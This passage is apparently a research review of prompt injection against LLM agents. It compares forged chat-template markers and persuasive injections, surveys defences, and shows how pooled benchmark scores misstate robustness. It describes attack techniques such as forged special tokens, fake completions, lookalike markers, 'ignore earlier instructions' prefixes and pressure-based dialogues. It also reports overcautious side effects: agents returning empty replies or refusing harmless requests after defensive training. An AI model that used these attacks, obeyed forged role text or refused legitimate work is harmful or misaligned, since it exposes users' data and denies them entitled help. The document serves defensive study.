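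Training can create such shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to follow the system message and treat the user message as data. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whichever message they were in.

Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced that problem, but the model still used another shortcut, giving special weight to text near the start of the input. In one test, it resisted every attack at first, but fewer than half once the researchers put a few general sentences before the main instruction. Changing only the position numbers the model receives with its tokens had a similar effect, so the cause was the instruction's distance from the start, not the meaning of the added sentences.

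Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. Before and after training, they tested it with a sentence telling it to ignore its restrictions. When the sentence was in the user message, the model refused 100% of requests before training and 99.8% after. When it was in the system message, where it should have had authority, refusals rose from 74% to 99.2%. The training had apparently taught the model to react to the sentence and pay less attention to who wrote it.

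### Recognising a role and obeying it

A model may have a usable internal signal about a conflict between instructions and still favour the lower-ranked one, so following the wrong instruction doesn't necessarily mean it misidentified the speaker. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on direct conflicts between system and user messages. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of these conflicts.

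Even so, the researchers could read a signal about how to resolve the conflict from the model's activations. When they strengthened that signal, compliance with the system message rose from 13% to 53%. Ye and colleagues attribute failures of the hierarchy to misperceived roles, and their experiments support this for text that imitates another speaker. The result from Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggests that misperceived roles don't fully explain the failures when both messages are genuine.

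### Which cue matters most

Four of these research groups emphasise different cues, and each has experimental evidence.

| Source | Main cue | What the key experiment changed | What it kept the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Writing style | The style of forged reasoning | The argument |
| Deng and colleagues | Tag-like syntax | The spelling of forged markers | The attacker's instruction |
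| Zhan and colleagues | Special tokens | The tokens that encode the markers | Every character |
| Edelman and colleagues | A mixture that varies by model | Misleading content or fake markers | The real special tokens |

Much of the disagreement arises because each experiment can measure only the cues it changes. The identity gap is measured between prompts with the same wording, so it can't show how much style contributes. The rewriting experiment never changed how a marker was encoded, so it can't show how much a special token would add. Both cues can have large effects, but neither result establishes that its cue matters most.

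Edelman and colleagues asked whether an attack works without special tokens, while Zhan and colleagues asked how much more often it works with them. The results on Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with both accounts, since the forged system message sometimes succeeded without special tokens and almost always succeeded with them. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a well-constructed imitation depends less on special tokens. This is true of Qwen3-8B, where a fake reply followed by a fake user message worked about equally well with and without them. A similar block on Llama-3.1-8B still had a gap of 55 points, so construction doesn't fully explain how much special tokens matter.

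Deng and colleagues' claim about tag-like syntax, based on the effect of removing the markers' brackets, needs the most revision. They also observed that a forged template drew the model's attention away from the genuine content, but all four accounts would predict that.

Zhan and colleagues tested the idea more directly by replacing the markers with meaningless lookalikes that kept the brackets and the length. On Qwen3-8B, the lookalikes succeeded 43 points less often than the real special tokens, while ordinary tokens that spelled the real markers succeeded only about 8 points less often. The brackets may be necessary on this model, but they aren't sufficient, and the spelling of the model's own markers seems to matter. gpt-oss-20b is less sensitive to the exact spelling, given its response to a ChatML header.

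The claim that style overrides markers is harder to reconcile with the results for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was almost never fooled by misleading content. Ye and colleagues probed only four open models, which they describe as having 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody outside Google can run such probes on Gemini. The methods also differ, since a probe reads activations and "Who said what" asks the model a question. Gemini could have the same internal confusion and still answer correctly, or Google may have trained it to resist this kind of content. Current evidence can't distinguish these possibilities.

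The studies also differ in what they let attackers do. Zhan and colleagues ran their own servers, where a forged marker could become a special token. Edelman and colleagues ruled out special tokens but left the attacker's text unescaped. The main style experiment placed forged reasoning in a user message, whereas most of the other attacks came through tool results. A deployed agent might re-encode markers, escape tool results, do both, or do neither, and the most useful cue for an attacker will depend on which of these defenses it uses.

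Edelman and colleagues propose that models follow a mixture of cues, which varies by model. This account fits the combined evidence best, but it is also the easiest to fit to any result. It would be more informative if it predicted which cue a new model will follow. None of the four groups varied style, marker spelling and token encoding together on the same model, so it is unclear whether the cues add to one another or whether one strong cue is enough on its own.

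## What each kind of defence stops

An agent's operator can intervene at several points between an incoming email and the action it leads to. The tokenizer determines which tokens the model receives, training shapes how the model treats them, and the software around the model determines which tool calls run. Bob could send an email with forged markers that make his request look like a new user message, or one that openly comes from him and gives a plausible reason for the request. A defence that stops one version may not stop the other.

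### Re-encoding at the tokenizer

Re-encoding turns the markers in Bob's forged message into ordinary tokens. It leaves the other version exactly as it was.

Even against forged markers, the benefit depends on whether the attacker keeps using the same ones. The large identity gaps on three model families came from a fixed attack not adapted to the defence. Zhan and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, who knew about the re-encoding and could change how they spelled the markers. In one test, the attacker had a few alternative spellings fixed in advance. In a harder test, the researchers picked the most effective spelling for each model on one set of cases and measured its success on another.

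| Model | No re-encoding | Re-encoding, spellings fixed in advance | Re-encoding, best spelling found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The best spelling came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended success rate. On GLM-4.5, re-encoding lowered the attacker's success rate by 46 points in the easier test and by less than 2 in the harder one. An attacker who can't test spellings on the target model may do worse, but anyone can download these four models and do so.

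Re-encoding is still worth having, since it costs almost nothing and, on most of these models, greatly weakens attacks that simply copy the template.

### StruQ's filter and training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), an early defence, combined a change to the input with training, and its tests scored real and imitated delimiters separately. Applications submit the developer's instruction and the data as two separate inputs, and a front end joins them using delimiters made of special tokens.

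The front end deletes any copy of those delimiters from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one string can join the pieces of another. It also deletes double hash marks, which had worked fairly well as a substitute for part of the real delimiter.

The training teaches a base model to follow only the instructions in the developer's part of the input. Half of the examples are normal. In a quarter, the data ends with an extra instruction taken from another example. In the remaining quarter, the extra instruction follows a fake answer and imitated delimiters, which make the original task look finished. In every example, the correct output responds only to the developer's instruction.

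Chen and colleagues tested the system on 208 tasks, using an injected instruction to print a fixed phrase. These are the attack success rates for Llama-7B.

| Attack | Undefended | With StruQ |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction alone | 6% | 0% |
| Extra instruction with an order to ignore earlier ones | 12% | 0% |
| Fake completion, unrelated delimiters | 29% | 0% |
| Fake completion, nine near-copies of the real delimiters | 61–92% | 0–1% |
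| Fake completion, real delimiters | 96% | 0% |
| Injection written for each task by another language model | 97% | 9% |
| Injection with an optimised string of tokens | 97% | 58% |

The filter and the training stop different attacks. The filter deletes real delimiters before they reach the model, and Chen and colleagues state that an attack using them would work without the filter. Near-copies of the delimiters get past the filter as ordinary tokens, but the trained model ignores them.

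This is an early separation of the two kinds of forgery, but it doesn't measure an identity gap. The undefended model's own delimiters were plain text, so its "real" and "imitated" delimiters differed in spelling, not in how the tokenizer encoded them. The defended model used special tokens, but the filter kept forged ones from reaching it.

The row for injections written by another model comes closest to a test of semantic manipulation. The attacking model wrote a new injection for each task, and 68% of those aimed at the StruQ models were close in meaning to the developer's instruction. The injections succeeded 9% of the time on Llama-7B and 36% on Mistral-7B, where the imitated delimiters almost never worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that StruQ's training didn't prepare the models for such attacks because its extra instructions were unrelated to the task.

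The optimised strings come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to choose tokens. They are unreadable, so they are neither forged markers nor arguments. A defence that stops both of Bob's emails could still fail against these strings.

The same experiments tested simple defences that only change the prompt. A warning not to follow instructions in the data lowered the success rate of a fake completion with real delimiters from 96% to 83% on undefended Llama-7B. A reminder of the original task, placed after the data, lowered it to 39%. Yang and colleagues found that how much such warnings help varies widely among newer models.

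### SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model on pairs of answers. Each input contains a real instruction and an injected one. The good answer responds to the real instruction, and the bad answer responds to the injected one. The method, called direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. The paper does not present SecAlign as a complete solution to prompt injection.

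The method had a serious side effect on larger models. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B and found that the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, which in an agent's conversation is often the user's request. In one example, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the agent returned an empty reply.

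Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the start of the data, which makes position a less reliable shortcut. It also uses answers the model itself wrote before training, so the model doesn't have to learn another model's style. With both changes, the agent completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 15.5% without the change in position.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | With Meta-SecAlign |
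|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, any of six fixed attacks | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| SEP, any of six fixed attacks | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, GCG | 98.1% | 47.1% |

AlpacaFarm and SEP are sets of general instructions to which the researchers added injections. The six fixed attacks include bare instructions, orders to ignore earlier text, and fake completions with imitated delimiters. An attack counts as successful on a case if any of the six works, so the results don't show which kind the training handles better. But if the combined success rate is as low as 0.5%, each of the six succeeded in at most 0.5% of cases.

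None of the six gives the model a reason to comply, so they provide little evidence about semantic manipulation. AgentDojo's "important message" mixes persuasion with structural cues. In that test and in InjecAgent, the agent had a second defence, which repeated the user's request after the tool's output.

The tests didn't include forgery with special tokens. Chen and colleagues assume that a well-written library prevents untrusted text from escaping its role. vLLM's default settings don't ensure this, so a developer who serves a Meta-SecAlign model with those settings would be relying on protection that the published results don't cover. Zhan and colleagues point out that their comparison of special and ordinary tokens would work on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, but they didn't run it on those models.

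Chen and colleagues state that prompt injection remains unsolved. Besides GCG, they cite later attacks based on search and reinforcement learning that also succeed against their model.

### Training on the instruction hierarchy

StruQ trains a model to ignore every instruction in the data. Instruction-hierarchy training is more selective, and in 2024 Wallace and colleagues used it to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions.

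"The Instruction Hierarchy" created training examples with compatible instructions by splitting a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placing them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, it learned to respond as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

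Wallace and colleagues used a simpler rule for tool results and treated every instruction in them as conflicting. They trained one model to write instructions that misled another when placed in search results, then trained the second model to give its original answer anyway. They left injections through other tools out of the training to test whether the defence also worked against those.

Training improved robustness by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of training. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often in two tests where those requests were designed to look like attacks. The example attacks consist of commands, pretexts and typed separators, so the results concern instructions in messages whose role is clear, much like Bob's openly persuasive email.

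Forgery may gain an attacker more against a model that follows the hierarchy. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that hierarchy training makes correct role labels a security requirement, because the model learns to give more influence to text in a privileged role. If an agent ignores every instruction in a tool result but obeys its user, an attacker gains a great deal by making a tool result look like a user message. GPT-5.4 readily obeys forged user messages, and models prefer special tokens more strongly after instruction tuning. Both findings fit this argument. A direct test would measure how often forgery succeeds on the same model before and after hierarchy training.

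Adding more levels doesn't address this problem, because a finer ranking is useful only if the model assigns each message to the right level. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to five levels and treats violations near the top as more severe.

### Whether training against one attack helps with another

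Edelman and colleagues tested whether training against one form of role spoofing protects against another. The two forms were misleading content and fake markers made of ordinary tokens. Both disguise the speaker, so neither is persuasion.

They began with a tiny model whose training imitated that of a real one. Its conversations were made of random tokens, with a different mix for each role that served as a writing style. The model had to respond differently to users and tools. It first trained mostly on text without message boundaries, then on conversations with special tokens, and finally on conversations in which some messages had the wrong style for their role.

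After the final stage, the model handled misleading content that had fooled it before, but it was fooled by fake markers it had previously resisted. An attack that combined the two worked both before and after this stage. The model's attention patterns suggest that the weakness changed because the model had first relied on nearby content, and the final stage taught it to look for role names after markers but not to tell real markers from fake ones.

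A toy model can show that this is possible but not that it happens in practice, so Edelman and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3.5-27B on their "Who said what" task, one to resist misleading content and the other to resist fake markers. They tested both on attacks that were not in either version's training data. The table shows the share of questions each version answered correctly.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
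|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version did perfectly on new examples of the attack it was trained against. Training against fake markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training against misleading content helped somewhat with unfamiliar marker formats, but not with Qwen's own, which an attacker would be most likely to copy.

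The test measures whether a model can name the source of a passage, not whether it obeys an injection, and it covers one large model. Edelman and colleagues also trained each version against only one kind of attack. StruQ suggests that mixed training can do better. When Chen and colleagues tested its training without the front end, the strongest of several fixed attacks succeeded 16% of the time after training on examples with a bare extra instruction, 3% after training on examples with fake completions, and 0% after training on both. A developer who trains only on the attacks in a benchmark could still raise the model's score while leaving it vulnerable to the other kind of attack.

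### Attaching a role to every token

Some researchers have changed the model so that every token carries its role, which the model otherwise has to infer from the markers. The server keeps track of which message each token came from, and an attacker who controls only the text can't change that information.

Edelman and colleagues describe several designs of this kind. Wu and colleagues, and separately Panickssery and Ackerman, proposed adding a role embedding, a learned vector that identifies the speaker, to every token. Wang and colleagues left gaps in the position numbers between messages so the model can detect the boundaries. Su and colleagues put each role in its own stream. Zhan and colleagues write that ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, also separates instructions from data at the embedding layer.

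In principle, these designs are well suited to stopping forgery. A forged marker in Bob's email would still carry the role vector of a tool result, even if the tokenizer had turned it into a special token. But a model with reliable role information may not use it. Current models still misattribute text, even though the real special tokens they already receive are enough to identify every speaker.

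Edelman and colleagues report that the papers on role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams found better resistance to prompt injection but did not test injections with forged markers. The improvement may therefore be entirely against attacks that didn't disguise the speaker. Role vectors should help less against Bob's persuasive email, since a model can correctly attribute the request to Bob and still follow it because of the reason he gives.

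### Detecting when the model has the wrong speaker

A detector can use the server's record of each message's role without changing the model. If the model treats part of a tool result as a user message, the detector can raise an alarm.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This caught every successful injection in their test, but it required extra computation, and attackers could defeat it with text aimed at the question. Such text reduced detection to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B and almost to zero on Gemma 4 31B.

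They used role probes, the classifiers that Ye and colleagues had used to study how models represent roles. Their version reads the model's activations at every token and estimates whether the model treats that token as part of a tool result. They trained it on artificial conversations in the model's own chat format, with random tokens as the content, so the training data contained no injections and no writing style from which the probe could guess the role. The detector flags a tool result if the activations at any token in it look too much like those of another role, so an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text.

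On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the injections, including those the direct question had missed, and raised no false alarms. They also did better than classifiers trained on real examples of injections. The classifiers trained only on content-based attacks did worst, which is another case of poor transfer.

The test counted only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, since it matters little if a detector misses attacks that never work. The clean data came from about 2,150 agent runs and conversations, too few to distinguish a detector with no false alarms from one with a false alarm every few thousand conversations. That difference would matter in a busy service. The injections were also fixed, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would detect text that an attacker had optimised to evade it.

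The detector can catch only role spoofing, and more data wouldn't change that. If Bob writes as himself and the agent forwards the inbox because his reason sounds convincing, the model has identified the speaker correctly, so there is no mismatch to detect. An operator also needs access to the model's activations, which is available with an open model but not through an ordinary commercial interface.

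### Rendering untrusted text as an image

A defence called Pictionary turns untrusted text into an image of that text, which a model with vision can read. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, based it on models' tendency to follow instructions in text over those in images. When they gave six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one in an image, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text. When given only one instruction, the models nearly always followed it in either form.

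An agent with this defence receives the user's request as text and every tool result as an image of black text on a white background. Forged markers in Bob's email would never pass through the tokenizer as text, so they couldn't become special tokens. The persuasive version of his email would also have less influence, because the defence applies to all instructions in the image, however they are written.

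Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with seven fixed templates, one of which forges chat markers. In their AgentDojo benchmark results, an attack on a case counts as successful if any of the seven templates works. Image rendering lowered the attack success rate from 83.1% to 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 29.2% to 7.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Because these results combine all seven templates, they can't be used to determine how much of the remaining success came from the forged markers.

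A smaller comparison gives more evidence about semantic manipulation. It used three templates that have no chat markers and rely on pretexts, such as a claim about how the task will be graded. Without a defence, at least one template worked in 71% to 88% of cases across three models. DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove injections, lowered the rate to between 12.5% and 32.1%. Image rendering lowered it to 3.6% on all three. However, nobody had optimised these attacks against each defence.

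Zhang and colleagues also gave Pictionary a much harder test. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking agents in AgentDojo's banking environment, and two automated methods searched for further attacks, including some optimised for images. The researchers then tried every collected attack on six models, and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any attack worked.

| Model | Tool results as text | Tool results as images |
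|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The defence helped greatly on some models and hardly at all on others. Part of the benefit could come from misreading, since an attack fails AgentDojo's check if the agent gets a digit of the attacker's account number wrong. Misreading seems to explain little of the benefit, though, because counting incomplete or incorrect attempts as successes raised the success rate for images by at most 6.2 points with the fixed templates.

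Misreading is a bigger problem for legitimate tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 57% of problems with images and 66% with text. An edit fails if the agent doesn't reproduce the existing code exactly, and the share of edit commands that failed for this reason rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with either format. In customer-service tasks, each of three models lost only about 1 to 2 points. Running the agents cost 26% to 55% more.

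The protection also depends on how developers currently train their models. When Zhang and colleagues trained three open models to follow harmless instructions in images, the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train agents to work from screenshots could weaken the defence without intending to. The defence also offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a scanned document.

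### Limiting what the agent can do

Software outside the model can restrict an agent's actions regardless of how the model interprets its input. Suppose a rule blocks the assistant from sending the contents of the inbox to an address that appeared only in an incoming email. Both of Bob's emails then fail, because the rule applies whether the model treated his text as the user's or acted on the reason he gave.

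Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* presents CaMeL, a system-level defence that isolates untrusted data from the control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run and in what order. Zhang and colleagues note that system-level designs can offer stronger, sometimes provable guarantees than defences inside the model, but take a lot of work to build and integrate.

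The distinction between forgery and persuasion matters less here, but it can still matter, depending on what the rules allow and how they check authorisation. An injection may still influence anything the rules allow, such as what the assistant writes in a summary. Wallace and colleagues suggest asking users to approve certain actions, but if the agent repeats Bob's reason in its request, that reason could persuade the user too. And if a second language model reads the conversation to check whether the user authorised an action, a forged user message could also mislead that model. Checking the application's own record of who sent each message avoids this problem.

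## How pooled benchmark scores misstate robustness

Many evaluations report one attack success rate for a mixture of forgery and persuasion, so the result depends partly on the proportion of each. An experiment that varied the two separately helps show how far this can distort a score.

### Four versions of one injection

*ChatInject* tests four versions of every attack, combining two kinds of content with two formats. The first kind of content is an instruction with a prefix telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The second is a seven-turn dialogue, written by GPT-4.1 and checked by hand, in which a user explains why the attacker's request is necessary and breaks it into harmless-looking steps, and the assistant agrees to carry it out. Each kind appears both as plain text and in the target model's own chat template.

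The evaluation covered six open models, using InjecAgent's 1,054 cases and 389 cases from three AgentDojo environments. On GLM-4.5, the bare instruction succeeded in 1 of the 389 AgentDojo cases (0.3%) as plain text, and in 79 (20.3%) when the same words were placed inside the model's template.

These are the average success rates across the six models.

| Benchmark | Plain instruction | Instruction in template | Plain dialogue | Dialogue in template |
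|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 5.18% | 32.05% | 19.97% | 38.97% |
| InjecAgent | 15.13% | 45.90% | 7.72% | 52.33% |

If formatting and content worked independently, their separate effects would add up. In AgentDojo, the template alone raises the plain instruction's attack success rate by 26.87 percentage points and the dialogue alone raises it by 14.79, for a total of 41.66. Using both raises it by only 33.79 points, about 8 fewer.

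In InjecAgent, the template alone adds 30.77 points and the dialogue alone subtracts 7.41. Using both adds 37.20 points, about 14 more than the sum of their separate effects. The two therefore reinforce each other in InjecAgent, whereas they partly overlap in the other benchmark. A tester who knew only the combined rate could not work out the separate rates.

*ChatInject* also reports averages over both benchmarks of 13.8% for the plain dialogue and 45.6% for the dialogue in a template. The first average hides the fact that the plain dialogue worked better than the plain instruction in AgentDojo but worse in InjecAgent.

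### Differences between models

The six-model averages also combine very different models. These are the AgentDojo results for each one.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction in template | Plain dialogue | Dialogue in template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 80.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 48.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
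| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 11.1% |

Almost all of the attack's success on gpt-oss-120b came from the template. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, the dialogue alone worked slightly better than the template alone. On Kimi-K2, adding the dialogue to the template cut the success rate by more than half. A defence against forged markers would look excellent on gpt-oss-120b and much less useful on Qwen3-235B-A22B.

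The InjecAgent average is also misleading because two models account for the plain dialogue's lower score. The plain dialogue did slightly better than the plain instruction on four of the six models, but the rate dropped from 50.1% to 16.6% on Llama-4-Maverick and from 16.5% to 1.6% on Grok-2.

A low attack success rate can also hide damage to the user's task. With no attack, gpt-oss-120b completed 66.7% of AgentDojo's user tasks. With the plain instruction in a tool result, it completed only 19.6%, even though the attack succeeded in just 0.3% of cases. According to *ChatInject*, the injection led the agent off task into extra tool calls that ended the run early.

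### What changed besides the persuasion

In this experiment, the dialogue and the template don't correspond cleanly to semantic manipulation and forgery. The plain dialogue has a label such as "User:" or "Assistant:" before each turn, while the plain instruction has none, and PIAtlas counts such written-out turns as structural spoofing. The dialogue is also much longer and omits the order to ignore earlier instructions, presenting the attacker's request as an addition to the user's task.

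The difference between the plain instruction and the plain dialogue therefore combines at least four changes: a reason to comply, role labels, extra length and the missing order. The template also adds a role to the bare instruction, but in the dialogue it only replaces labels that already name the speakers. This may partly explain why the two effects aren't additive in AgentDojo.

A smaller comparison kept the template with its forged markers and changed only the conversation. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to adapt human-written jailbreak dialogues to prompt injection and compared them with their own dialogues in AgentDojo. On GLM-4.5, the success rate was 27.5% with the adapted dialogues and 48.1% with the researchers' own. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, the rates were 76.3% and 80.5%. The 21-point difference on GLM-4.5 must therefore come from what the dialogues contained. In tests of particular persuasion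 techniques, time pressure and the threat of social punishment generally worked better than negotiation.

In another comparison, the researchers kept the instruction but replaced the template's characters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a person might not notice.

| Model | Plain instruction | Lookalike template | Real template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 17.5% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
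| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.0% | 1.5% | 17.2% |

The lookalike template barely helped the attacker. But Zhan and colleagues point out that the lookalikes changed both the characters and the tokens, so this result can't show which change mattered.

A further test added forged reasoning or a forged tool call after the instruction, using the model's own markers. On GLM-4.5 in AgentDojo, the forged reasoning raised the success rate from 20.3% to 24.8%, and the forged tool call raised it to 36.0%. On gpt-oss-120b, they lowered it slightly, from 51.4% to 48.6% and 47.4% respectively. The forged reasoning was a word of agreement inside the model's reasoning markers, so a benchmark that recorded this attack only as "template forgery" could not separate the effect of the word from that of the markers.

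### One model's template against another

A benchmark usually contains fixed text, so whoever writes it has to choose which model's markers to forge. In *ChatInject*'s tests on InjecAgent, an instruction written in GLM-4.5's own template succeeded against that model in 57.2% of cases, but one written in any of six other models' templates succeeded in at most 0.3%. A benchmark written with ChatML markers would therefore make GLM-4.5 look almost immune to forged templates.

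Kimi-K2's vulnerability was less specific to its own template. That template worked in 67.3% of cases and Qwen's in 53.7%, but GLM-4.5's worked in only 9.7%, less than the 15.6% for plain text. Foreign templates generally worked better the more they resembled the target's own.

They also attacked three closed models, all since superseded, with templates from seven families of open models. The closed models' own templates are secret, so every attack used a template written for another model.

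| Model | Benchmark | Plain instruction | Best of seven templates | Templates that beat plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 9.6% | 31.7% (Qwen-3) | 3 |
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 6.4% | 40.1% (gpt-oss) | 5 |
| Grok-3 | InjecAgent | 2.3% | 50.9% (Gemma-3) | 7 |
| Grok-3 | AgentDojo | 8.2% | 37.0% (Grok-2) | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | InjecAgent | 1.4% | 27.4% (Qwen-3) | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AgentDojo | 8.2% | 10.3% (Gemma-3) | 2 |

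The templates beat plain text in 31 of the 42 comparisons, so forged templates are a threat even to models whose format the attacker doesn't know. But the best result from the seven templates overstates the threat from an attacker with only one attempt, who would have to guess which template to use.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, the seven templates had an average success rate of about 5%, compared with 8.2% for plain text. Adding the templates to a benchmark of plain-text injections would lower the pooled attack success rate, and Gemini would appear more robust because the tester had added attacks that were less effective against it.

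The researchers suggest that closed models are vulnerable because their templates resemble those of popular open models. This is plausible for related models such as gpt-oss and GPT-4o. But models also respond to imitation markers made of ordinary tokens, and markers from another model's template usually reach the model as ordinary tokens. Qwen's ChatML markers may be an exception on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI designed ChatML. OpenAI's server might have converted those markers to special tokens, split them or removed them, and an outsider can't tell which from the results.

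### Defences that catch one ingredient

The same study tested three defences that only change the prompt, on Qwen3-235B-A22B and Grok-3. One puts delimiters around tool results and tells the model not to obey anything between them. Another repeats the user's request after the tool result. The last warns the model to ignore instructions in tool results, including any formatted with a chat template.

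With any of these defences in place, attacks that used templates or dialogues still succeeded more often than the plain-text baselines did with no defence. The risk of relying on such a prompt therefore remained high. The comparison changes both the attack and the defence, so it does not show how much each defence helped. Measuring that would require comparing the same attack's success rate with and without the defence.

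The results for two detectors, ProtectAI's open classifier and the commercial service Lakera Guard, are more informative. Both scan a tool result and block it if it looks like an injection. They lowered the success rate of all four versions of the attack, but the plain dialogue got through relatively often. It succeeded more often than the dialogue in a template, although the two differed only in their role markers.

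Adding the forged template raised the dialogue's success rate on Qwen3-235B-A22B in AgentDojo from 60.9% to 80.5% when no detector was used, but it also made the attack easier to detect. The researchers conclude that the detector responds mainly to the template markers and much less to the persuasion. Such a detector would score highly on a benchmark made up mostly of forged templates, but an attacker could do better against it by leaving the markers out.

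Both detectors also made the agents less useful. After a single alarm, the software discards the whole tool result, including the information the user needed. The ProtectAI classifier raised many false alarms, so agents often received blank tool results.

### What the benchmarks contain

Damianakis and Psounis labelled the attack templates in thirteen benchmarks, so we can compare the mix of templates in each. An attack template here is the reusable wording around the attacker's request, and it may contain nothing from a chat template. Besides AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the thirteen include Agent Security Bench (ASB), which tests agents that use tools, and BrowseSafe, which tests browser agents. The last row covers their sample from the LLMail-Inject competition.

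| Source | Templates labelled | Structural spoofing | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 36 | 94% | 89% |
| ASB | 2,000 | 40% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 20% | 0% |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 33% | 82% |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 35% | 29% |
| LLMail-Inject | 4,000 | 76% | 67% |

The label behind AgentDojo's 94% covers text structure of every kind, most of which involves no special tokens, so the figure is not evidence that the benchmark tests forged markers thoroughly. AgentDojo's "important message" attack counts because of its notice tag. The other kinds of structure Damianakis and Psounis describe in the agent benchmarks are fake completions and text shaped like tool output. None of these needs a chat-template marker, so re-encoding could leave the AgentDojo score unchanged even if it worked perfectly against real forgeries.

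AgentDojo's results are also hard to separate by technique afterwards. If 94% of 36 templates contain structural spoofing and 89% contain social engineering, at least 30 contain both, and a successful attack with one of those 30 could be due to either technique.

ASB's 2,000 templates come from five basic wordings, each combined with 400 tool names, so the 40% represents two wordings out of five. Because ASB is so large and has no social engineering, excluding it would raise the overall share of templates with social engineering from 29% to about 52%. The share with structural spoofing would fall only slightly, from 35% to about 32%.

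These shares describe the templates in a collection, which may differ from the attacks used to produce a published score. For example, if a tester runs every AgentDojo case with the "important message" template, the score measures only that template, and the other 35 don't affect it.

#### The LLMail-Inject competition

Competitors in LLMail-Inject faced defences that included classifiers, a detector of changes in the model's task, and a language model judge. They could see whether an attempt worked and try again. Their attacks used structural spoofing and social engineering more than twice as often as the benchmark templates did. The difference was larger for obfuscation, which appeared in 69% of competition templates and 5% of benchmark templates. Only 4% of competition templates belonged to a single class, compared with 38% of benchmark templates.

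Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks contain too little of what attackers use against a defended system. The concern is reasonable, and the differences are too large for labelling errors to explain. When they corrected the shares using a person's labels, social engineering in the competition fell from 67% to 59% and structural spoofing stayed at 76%.

The 76% is good evidence that attackers facing a defence turn to structure, but it doesn't show that structure made their attacks succeed. The competition figures describe what people tried, and only 1.4% of distinct submissions across the whole competition achieved their goal. The labelled sample also over-represents attempts that got the assistant to call its email tool, because the released data behind it includes all of those but only about half of the first phase's submissions. The figures also come from a single competition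 with one simulated assistant.

### A worked example of pooling

Suppose a share *f* of a benchmark's cases contains forged markers and the rest are plain text. The pooled attack success rate is then:

pooled rate = *f* × (rate for forged cases) + (1 − *f*) × (rate for plain cases)

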